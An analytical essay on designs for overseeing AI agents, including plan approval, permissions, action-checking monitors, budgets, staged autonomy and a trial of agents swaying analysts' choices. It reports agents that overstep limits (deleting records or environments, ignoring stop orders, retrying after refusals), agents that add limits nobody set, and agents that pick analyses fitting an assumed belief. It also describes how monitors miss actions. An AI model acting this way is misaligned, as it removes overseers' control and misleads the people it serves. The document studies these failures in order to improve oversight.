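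These results are probably better than a real client would get. The simulated client knew every requirement, and a second model checked its replies before the agent received them. A real client, such as a finance director, may not know which backups the law requires. *Asking What Matters* (2026) therefore separates whether a question matters to the outcome from whether the user can answer it, and trains models on both.

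For software work, *RealSWE* (2026) advises finding out the desired behaviour when fixing a bug and the motivation when adding a feature. The motivation matters for the cloud bill too. A one-year contract is a poor choice if the company only has to get through a bad quarter, but it may be the best of the five measures if the company wants lower costs for good.

Training can make agents better at deciding when to ask for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask based on how valuable the answer would be. It asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions, and across vague and clear instructions together, it was right 84% of the time about whether a question was needed. The second figure is more informative, because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first. Current products also show some sign of asking in ordinary use. On complex tasks, Claude Code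 stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

### Several plans instead of one

Instead of asking an open question, the agent can put complete alternatives in front of the director. Three combinations of the five measures save exactly $100,000:

- Switch off the test servers, use smaller machines and sign the contract.
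- Switch off the test servers, use smaller machines and close the analytics service.
- Sign the contract, close the analytics service and delete the old backups.

The director ranks the plans, and the agent also learns some of her priorities from the order. If she puts the two plans that close the analytics service at the bottom, the agent learns that she wants to keep the service, which she may not have thought to mention.

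The evidence for this design is mostly indirect. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but not steadily more often as the intention became vaguer. The researchers' explanation is that an agent can see the possible targets and ask which one the user means, whereas a vague intention gives it nothing concrete to ask about. Writing out alternatives gives the agent specific options to ask about when the intention is vague.

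Several plans also raise the chance that at least one is acceptable. If each had a 60% chance, independently of the others, three plans would give

1 − 0.4³ = 94%

But plans from one model are not independent. If the agent doesn't know that the analytics service produces the customers' invoices, all its estimates for closing the service will be wrong in the same way. Agents also tend to choose from a narrow range, as Zhong and colleagues found with research tasks. It may help to require each plan to give up something different, and to include one that misses the target, such as a 10% cut with no loss of service.

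A person can also rank options badly. TASTE reports that its own team favoured an AI-written proposal that the fellowship's selectors then ranked last.

### Approval of a written plan

Once the director has chosen a combination, the agent writes a plan listing every server and contract it will affect, the expected saving, how to reverse each step, and its assumptions. Until she approves the plan, the agent can read the company's systems but not alter them.

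People seem to read plans. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts for actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but they reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic data reported by the vendor Hyrax. Some of the difference may arise because plans are wrong more often than single commands, or because rejecting a plan is the usual way to request a small change, but in both cases users are still deciding what the agent should do.

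A plan also lets the director catch a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it. After the conversation with the client, Li and colleagues had each agent answer questions about the requirements, separately from the run that wrote the software. Depending on the model, the software met 86% to 91% of the requirements the agent had answered correctly about, and 34% to 68% of those it had answered wrongly about. A mistaken statement in a plan is therefore a good warning of trouble, but a correct one doesn't guarantee that the software will match it. Agents explained 6% to 8% of all the requirements correctly but failed to implement them.

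Plan approval fails if the agent doesn't keep to the plan. Oota and colleagues found that agents often depart even from plans they wrote themselves, so the software around the agent has to compare each action with the plan and block any that don't match. Approval also fails if the plan is too vague. A line such as "remove unused storage" leaves the agent to decide later what counts as unused, so the director has approved that decision without seeing it.

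Strict enforcement of a plan causes a problem when the agent learns something new. Suppose it discovers halfway through that the analytics service produces the invoices. Continuing would follow the plan exactly but would be a serious mistake. The plan should therefore state its assumptions, for example that only the marketing team uses the service. If one proves false, the agent has to come back for a new decision.

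### Permissions by scope and reversibility

Another design grades actions by how much of the company they affect and whether anyone can undo them. The agent might be free to read all usage records and switch off test servers, have to ask before changing anything customers use, and be unable to sign contracts or delete backups.

The risk varies greatly with what an action affects. In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents went beyond the intended scope in at most 38% of runs when a task changed one contained thing, such as a file or a branch of code. On shared systems that direct traffic or manage the capacity of many services at once, they did so in 60% to 77% of runs. Ji and colleagues conclude that full autonomy is reasonable for contained tasks but that a person should stay involved in shared ones. Moving applications to smaller machines looks routine but is a shared task.

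Asking a person to approve every irreversible action needn't take much time. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API appeared irreversible, which would mean eight requests per thousand actions. About half of the activity in the study was software engineering, so a job that involves contracts and deletions will contain more irreversible actions.

Sometimes a company can also make an action reversible. The agent could move the old backups to cheaper storage for 90 days and delete them only if nobody objects. The company would save less at first, but a wrong guess would cost only what it takes to retrieve the files, instead of $500,000.

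However, the label "reversible" is too crude. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an Amazon coding tool that decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The deletion counts as reversible because someone could rebuild the environment, but customers had no service in the meantime. An action's grade should depend on how long recovery takes and who has to wait for it.

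Access controls also have to enforce the limits, not only the instructions. In another of Huang's cases, an investor who was building software with an agent from Replit wrote his key constraints in capital letters, but on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of business executives. If the agent in the cloud example has no credentials for deleting backups, it can't delete them, however it interprets the instruction.

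Huang's main criticism applies to every system that grants permission one action at a time. People authorise a task and the system checks each operation separately, but the harm comes from their combined effect. Moving one application to a smaller machine is harmless, but after forty such moves the company may have no spare capacity on its busiest day of the year. Permissions therefore also need a cumulative limit, such as removing no more than a tenth of capacity in a week.

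Permissions also tend to grow. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, warns in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* that an agent can gradually gain access to more tools without anyone checking whether its original task still requires them. Agents are often too restricted as well. Sandboxing an agent is safe, but someone has to configure each new ability it needs, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out. Agents can also impose limits on themselves that nobody set. In *OptionWorld*, such limits were the main problem in 30% of Qwen's classified failures but only 2% of GPT-6 Astra's. Some agents may therefore benefit as much from a list of permitted actions as from a list of forbidden ones.

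### An automatic check of each action

A person can't read every command, so some developers have a second model do it. In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks each action for destructive effects, such as deleting many files at once, before it runs. In the cloud example, the classifier would let the agent switch off a test server but probably stop a command that deleted every server in an account.

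Anthropic uses a check of this kind on its own agents. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and that a monitor checked every action before it was executed, usually within seconds. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards. According to Business Today, it picks out one or two in every thousand transcripts, or about 100,000 a week, and sends the 50 most serious to people.

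The coverage is impressive, but the block rate doesn't show how well the monitor works. If one action in 50,000 was dangerous, there were about 20,000 dangerous actions in August, and the monitor could have stopped them all. If one in 10,000 was dangerous, there were 100,000, and the monitor stopped at most a fifth of them. To tell these cases apart, someone has to plant dangerous actions and count how many the monitor catches.

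Anthropic has tested the classifier that checks commands in Claude Code. According to Hyrax's account of the test, people approving actions by hand blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. People caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change. This is strong evidence that the classifier catches more than people who click through prompts routinely, but weaker evidence that it catches more than a specialist reviewing one important change.

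Resilient Cyber reports a less favourable miss rate from an earlier Anthropic evaluation, in which the check missed 17% of real actions where Claude had gone further than the user wanted and wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary ones. At that false-alarm rate, a billion decisions would have led to about four million blocks, almost 200 times as many as Anthropic reported for August. The internal monitor must therefore work differently, be much more lenient, or handle very different traffic, so its miss rate may not be the same. Anthropic warned that the check doesn't replace careful human review "on high-stakes infrastructure". Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test on ambiguous maintenance requests in which the check missed most of the risky actions.

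The check does clearly reduce interruptions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. But the check requires extra computing. Srikumar and Nguyen's *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (2026) cites an increase of more than 20% in running costs for a related check that screens a model's outputs as it produces them, and adds that people still have to review the alerts. Checking after the fact is easier but can't prevent anything. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review of an internal coding session arrives about half an hour later. By then the backups would be gone.

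The main weakness is that the check looks for dangerous actions, and an agent can pursue a badly chosen goal using only safe ones. The agent can shut down the analytics service, which costs $40,000 a month, with an ordinary command it is allowed to use. A classifier that reads the command can't tell that the finance team needs the service to close its books. As Arora puts it, a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". If the company has never written down which services it must keep, the monitor has nothing to compare the command with.

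### Budgets and stopping rules

A budget limits the time and money an agent can use before someone reviews its work, and a stopping rule sets the conditions under which it must stop. The director might allow two days and $2,000 of computing. The agent would stop once it had saved $100,000 a month. Without that limit, it might keep cutting because more savings look like more success. It would also stop if web pages took 10% longer to load or a system denied it access.

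A budget limits an agent's losses but doesn't improve its decisions. Kirgis and colleagues' agents made bad decisions whether they left much of their budget unspent or used it up early.

High token use can be a useful sign that something is wrong, though (tokens are the units of text in which developers measure a model's work). When Huang and colleagues left the context vague or missing, agents used about 62% more tokens than with complete instructions, yet their success rate fell from 76.5% to about 24%. They were probably searching for information that a person could have supplied. An agent that has used 50% more tokens than similar jobs usually need should therefore ask a question before it gets more.

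Arora thinks a system should also treat a refusal followed by a new attempt as a red flag. One of OpenAI's agents, assigned to summarise public data on medical spending, tried a different route after an Australian government website refused it access. A rule like this would also have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

An agent may not obey an order to stop, so the software that runs it has to enforce the order. Huang describes a researcher at Meta whose agent began deleting her email in bulk. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued until she ended the process herself. Stopping the cloud agent reliably means withdrawing its credentials.

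If the budget runs out halfway through a move to smaller machines, the company pays for both the old machines and the new ones. The plan should mark the points where the agent can safely stop, and the budget should reserve enough to reach the next one. An agent can also satisfy every rule about this month's bill by pushing a payment into next month, which saves the company nothing. Someone has to check the total over several months before calling the job done.

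### Widening authority in stages

All these designs take people's time, and a company will want to relax them for an agent that chooses well. Users seem to do this by intuition. Anthropic's February study found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had partly replaced advance approval with monitoring. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for several of its plans, which gave many agents more freedom at once, regardless of their record with a particular user.

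A more careful company would begin by recording the agent's choices without acting on them. Each month the agent lists the costs it would cut, and the experts who run the systems make their own list without seeing the agent's. The company compares the two lists and tracks the results. Agreement with the experts is only a provisional test, since they make mistakes too. If the agent would have kept a service that the experts closed and then had to reopen, the disagreement counts in the agent's favour.

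When its record is good enough, the agent gets authority over one type of decision, such as switching off test servers, and people keep making the rest. Reviewers still check a random sample of the agent's decisions, and a good record on test servers doesn't count towards getting authority over contracts.

The size of the record matters. Suppose the agent makes a serious error with probability p in each case and the cases are independent. The chance of no serious error in n cases is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible at the 95% level, set this chance to 5%:

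(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

After 300 cases without a serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 cases are too few to establish that. One serious error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Combined with the asking rule, this shows how much evidence an agent needs before it may stop asking. The agent should ask when its chance of error exceeds c/L, so the company needs a record long enough to bring the bound below c/L, which takes about 3L/c cases without a serious error. For the test servers, where L is $200 and c is $50, 12 cases are enough. Moving applications takes 120 cases at the old labour cost of $2,000. The backups take 30,000, which would take a company making ten such decisions a week almost 58 years. The company should keep that decision with a person even if the agent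 is excellent at it, because the company will never have enough evidence to know.

The calculation depends on the cases being independent, and they often aren't. If the agent switches off 300 servers in 30 batches, applying one definition of "idle" to each batch, it has made only 30 decisions, and the upper bound on its error rate is about 9.5%. The company also has to fix the number of cases in advance. An agent that errs 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error, so it will eventually pass if the company keeps restarting the count until it gets a clean run.

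The count restarts with a new model because the record describes the old one. The new model may be better on average and still make errors that the old one never made. Safeguards also need updating. Help Net Security describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, who point out that a new model behaves differently as soon as it goes live, while the monitor's rules are based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them. Changing the agent software around the same model can matter too. When Huang and colleagues switched from one kind to another, the average success rate on incomplete instructions rose by 8.6 points for one model and fell by 8.1 for another.

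A new kind of task also resets it, because the 300 cases came from the old kind. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of Huang and colleagues' five models when instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth when instructions were incomplete. A company that had tested them only on complete instructions would have chosen the wrong models for incomplete ones.

If developers release a new model every few months, an agent might never build up a long enough record. The company can shorten the wait by giving the new model the old cases and comparing its choices with the experts', which takes hours instead of months. This restores only part of the evidence, because there is no outcome to compare when the new model chooses something nobody tried, and the old cases may resemble each other more than they resemble next year's. A good result on the old cases is probably enough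 to restore the agent's authority over decisions that are easy to reverse, but for contracts the company should start a new record.

Authority also has to be easy to withdraw. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers found that public documents from AI developers name a role that can approve a model's temporary use before an audit is complete, but none that would end it. Before the company in the example grants the agent any permissions, it should name the person who can take them away.

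## Whether human approval keeps the decision in human hands

When the finance director approves a plan to cut the cloud bill, most of these designs treat the decision as hers. It is hers only if her approval depended on her own judgment. Suppose the agent had argued for closing the analytics service instead of signing the contract. If she would have approved that just as readily, the agent made the choice and she confirmed it. Researchers can't tell this from one approval, but they can test for it by giving similar people agents that argue for different options.

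### A coin flip behind the agent's advice

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, published October 2026) reports such an experiment. Fifty professionals who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, used Claude Code to advise the fictional farming cooperative on its advisory programme. Before making a recommendation, they had to settle four questions of method. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and OBOZ.UA's *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями* gives the share of analysts who ended up with the option their agent favoured.

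| Choice | Options | Went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or larger producers count for more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare adjusted levels of productivity, or compare changes over time | 82% |
| Farms covered | The whole membership, or only farms in the programme | 81% |

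A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each choice, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had to make the best case for its option without misrepresenting the data, and drop that option if the evidence went against it. An agent with no influence would have matched the analyst's choice about half the time. Across the four choices, the agent matched it 86% of the time.

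The trial's main estimate expresses the same result as a difference. If analysts follow the agent with probability f whichever option it favours, they pick a given option with probability f when the agent favours it and 1 − f when it doesn't. The agent's influence is then

f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1

With f at 0.86 this is 72 percentage points, which is what Herdagdelen and colleagues found.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* notes that this difference is significant in the unadjusted analysis (p = 0.037) but not in the main one (p = 0.069), and that both tests are one-sided. Two-sided tests would roughly double both p-values, so the direct effect is uncertain.

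By that stage the analysts had an estimate of the programme's benefit and a threshold to compare it with, which left less room for argument. But the agent had already influenced how they calculated the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned preferences about the method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst can therefore make the last decision independently even though earlier choices have mostly determined the outcome.

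### What the analysts believed about their choices

Most analysts accurately remembered what they had chosen. Of those who answered the closing questionnaire, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to OBOZ.UA, the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who thought it had taken the lead. Mediafax reports in *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* that analysts who had followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others.

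When the analysts had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. People who have thought about an argument and been persuaded also repeat it, so the repetition doesn't prove that the analysts accepted the arguments without thinking. But a manager reading these justifications could not have told which choices came from the analyst. Asking the analysts would not have helped much either, because they gave similar answers whether the agent had influenced them a little or a lot.

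The 86% probably overstates what happens in ordinary work. Herdagdelen and colleagues made the agents favour an option on every choice, whereas a normal agent may have no strong preference or may describe both sides. The trial also covered only one task, and no real farm depended on the answer. An analyst who knew the cooperative and had to face its members might have argued more.

Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used one, and six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. The agent may well have prevented errors, but the 11 were less experienced on average and had chosen not to use it, so the comparison can't show how much it helped.

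### When deference is harmless

TecnoAndroid argues that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument doesn't mean giving up intellectual independence. This is a reasonable objection, since both options were defensible at every step and an analyst who accepted the agent's choice made no mistake. People also hand over such choices for good reasons. Clubic's *Un ingénieur de Claude Code alerte sur les compétences* reports that Addy Osmani, an engineer on the Claude Code team, let an AI choose among three equally rated hotels and would do so again.

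However, choosing between two defensible options can partly be a choice of goal. Yield per hectare matters most to a cooperative short of land, and yield per unit of cost to one short of money. The analyst should therefore choose by finding out what the cooperative needs. The coin flip had nothing to do with those needs, yet it determined the measure for 92% of analysts.

The other problem appears only when many people use the same model. Suppose 20 research teams study the same question, and the model's preference between two methods is as arbitrary as a coin flip. If every team follows it with probability f, the correlation ρ between any two teams' choices is (2f − 1)², or about 0.52 when f is 0.86. The number of independent teams that would even out the arbitrary choice equally well is

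n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 20 teams this is about 1.8, and it stays below two no matter how many teams join. On average 17 of the 20 would choose the same method, which a reader would probably take for a consensus. The choices of teams without AI aren't fully independent either, because those teams follow common fashions, but they don't all get their advice from one source.

In a report on its early-2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic also warns that AI's distinctive analytical choices could shape what people collectively know about the economy and society.

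It is less clear whether different agents share the same preferences. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh et al. (2026) ran two coding agents with neutral and with biased instructions. Under neutral instructions, one agent averaged about 55 statistical models per run and the other about 18. Across 193 analytical decisions, the changes biased instructions produced in one agent were unrelated to those in the other (r = −0.03). A field that uses several agents may therefore keep much of its variety in analysis. However, with only 20 runs per condition, the study could easily have missed moderate effects.

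An agent can also adopt the preferences of the person who is supposed to check its work. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, although nobody had asked them for a particular result. They tried many analyses and tended to report one that fitted the assigned belief. If a user reveals what they expect to find, the agent may report statistics that support it, and the user will probably find that result easy to approve.

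Newer agents may resist this better. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a negative effect even though its instructions implied support for immigration. Eleven of 20 runs with the opposite slant produced the same analysis. Even so, the agent had tried six outcomes and chosen the one with "the clearest negative estimate". Correcting for that search raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. That is still below the usual 5% threshold, but someone who saw only the final analysis would have thought the evidence was stronger than it was.

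### Automation bias

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on an automated system *automation bias*. An Inc. Russia article on work at Anthropic describes two forms of it. People miss a problem that the system hasn't flagged, or they follow its recommendation despite contradictory information. According to a Drexel University professor cited in the article, reliability makes this worse. After the system has worked well for months, an employee learns that checking rarely changes anything. The employee then gets the blame when the system finally makes a mistake.

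Researchers usually measure the bias with questions that have right answers. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, whose work Clubic summarises, gave 1,372 people puzzles designed to mislead intuition. Compared with people who had no AI, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. If the assistant is right with probability a, and people rely on it equally whatever a is, the average change in accuracy is

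25a − 15(1 − a) = 40a − 15

Relying on the assistant improves average accuracy whenever the assistant is right more than 37.5% of the time, and the gain is 21 points when it is right 90% of the time. Relying on a good assistant is therefore sensible on average, even though it makes people worse at catching the errors that remain. That may satisfy an employer who wants accurate answers, but it should not satisfy one who put the person there to catch errors.

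TecnoAndroid reports stronger effects in five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, with 3,132 participants. People answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know, and the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. A real assistant is rarely wrong every time, so these results show how people treat bad suggestions but are a poor guide to their average performance with AI.

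Unlike the other two, the October trial used choices that had no right answer. It shows that the agent's preference determined most of what the analysts chose, but it can't show that they relied on the agent too much. Measuring the agent's influence is more useful than measuring overreliance for working out who decided.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

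These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. An agent that helps analyse a farm programme would probably not count as high-risk.

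The trial gives some reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since analysts who thought the agent had led were influenced about as much as those who thought they had led themselves. But the analysts formed these views afterwards and nobody had warned them, so a warning at the right moment might still help.

Article 14 goes further for one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This safeguard is stronger when the two can compare the images themselves. Two analysts who each consult the same agent about a choice of method would be much less independent.

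### How people approve in ordinary use

People who use agents a lot read fewer of the agents' actions in advance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's measurements of Claude Code, the share of sessions with full automatic approval rises gradually from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with about 750. Some of the rise may reflect who keeps using Claude Code, because people who dislike unsupervised agents are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

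Experienced users interrupt in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. If interruptions are independent, about 31% of experienced users' four-turn sessions would have at least one, compared with 19% for new users. Stepping in when something goes wrong works for a command that fails or a file that shouldn't have changed. It wouldn't have helped the analysts in the trial, because the agent gave an honest argument for a sound method and nothing went wrong that they could have noticed.

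A person also has to be watching to step in. The agent's median turn has stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The growth was steady across model releases, which suggests that better models were only part of the cause and that users were also assigning more ambitious tasks or trusting the agent more.

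People now have so little attention to spare that they are under pressure to approve agents' work quickly. Inc. Russia reports that agents at Anthropic spend 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to reply. Someone with several idle agents has a reason to accept a plausible proposal and move on. Review was already a bottleneck at companies with far fewer agents.

### What scientists want to keep

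The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) interviewed 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026. The researchers were happy to hand agents work on large datasets, code, documentation and repetitive administration, partly to have more time for fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas. Their conditions for trusting an agent concerned validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

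They often wanted to verify how an agent had reached its answer, including which sources it had left out, whether it had used the method they asked for, and which files it had opened. Several compared AI summaries with the original publications. Some worried about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis, which is close to what the agents with assigned beliefs did.

Ai2 concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on, how agents work and how to evaluate them. Some interviewees also wanted to protect their own expertise. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person responsible had learned nothing from producing it.

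Seventeen people from the institute's existing network can't represent scientists in general, and an interview records what people want rather than what they do. That difference matters because the trial's analysts formally had the control that the interviewees asked for, but seldom used it. They could have rejected the agent's method at any point. Checking sources and methods would catch an agent that cited a paper wrongly or ignored an instruction, but not one that argued for one of two good methods and said little about the other.

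### Deciding before the agent speaks

One remedy is for people to write down their own choice before seeing the agent's. Osmani does this before any serious task, even if his first hypothesis is bad. He finds it hard to imagine an alternative after reading a well-written answer.

The trial offers indirect evidence on whether this works. Some analysts had expressed a preference before the agent argued for an option. Mediafax reports that 60% of them switched when the agent disagreed and only 6% did when it agreed, so 94% stayed with the agent's option in the second case. The coin made the two cases about equally likely, so these analysts ended up with the agent's option about (94 + 60)/2 = 77% of the time. That is lower than the overall 86%, so having a view seems to help, but only somewhat.

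This did not test the remedy, because the analysts who had a preference were not randomly chosen and nobody had asked them to write it down. A proper test would randomly assign half the analysts to record a choice first. Some would have nothing to record, since experts often form a view only while working with the data. But even if recording a choice didn't reduce switching, the records would show how often the agent had changed the analysts' minds, which can't be learned from the analysts' own accounts.

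A person who has a view can also tell the agent what it is. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested this on the model GLM-5.2 with a medical analysis. In one version, the researchers asked for the total effect of an exposure on disease. In another, they also pointed out that follow-up visits and medication came after the exposure, because holding these constant can hide part of the effect. They conclude that framing may sway an agent less when the user knows which analysis is right and signals it clearly. The test used an AI agent, but it measured the agent's choices rather than how much a person defers to the agent.

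### Hiding the preference or arguing both sides

An agent could describe the options without recommending one. The trial can't show how well this works, because every agent in it had a preference. A preference is also hard to hide completely, since an agent can reveal it by describing one option first or in more detail. And when one option is better, the person loses useful advice. Showing the recommendation only after the person has chosen would avoid that loss.

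Asking an agent for the case against its recommendation is easier. Osmani asks what would have to be true for an answer to be wrong, then runs a test to find out. Turner suggests standing instructions that make an agent state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Both habits are sensible, but neither writer reports testing them. A model may write a weak case against its own recommendation. The October experiment would be easy to extend with a second agent that argues for the other option. If analysts then divided about evenly, one-sided advice would explain most of the 86%. If they still followed the first agent, the more likely cause would be that it was the one doing the work.

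### Fewer but larger approvals

Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission prompts. Asking them to approve a whole plan, or only the risky actions, reduces the number of requests. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* explains that the Claude Code team has applied this to its own code, using a classifier that sorts each change by risk. Low-risk changes need no human approval once they pass the automated checks, medium-risk changes need one approver, and the riskiest need two.

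Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by over 40%. This evidence from real use is encouraging, but the company was reporting its own results, and the team improved its automated reviews over the same period. The share undone is also weak evidence of whether the changes were worth making.

Asking people to approve only the larger decisions can reduce their influence. In the trial, the largest decision was whether to recommend expanding or discontinuing the programme, and the four smaller decisions had largely settled it. An analyst who approved only that recommendation would have had even less influence.

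Agents can run many analyses with little effort, which could help to find the small choices that deserve a person's attention. Four choices with two options each give 2⁴ = 16 possible analyses, and an agent could run them all. If the recommendation is the same in all 16, the analyst can safely leave the method to the agent. If only the measure of productivity changes it, the analyst has one question to take to the cooperative. The agent should say that this choice matters without revealing which option favours expansion, or the analyst may pick the result they like. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) has already had agents running on four models analyse the same data independently, each choosing its own variables and methods. Another trial would need to test whether people defer less when they receive such a list of decisive choices.
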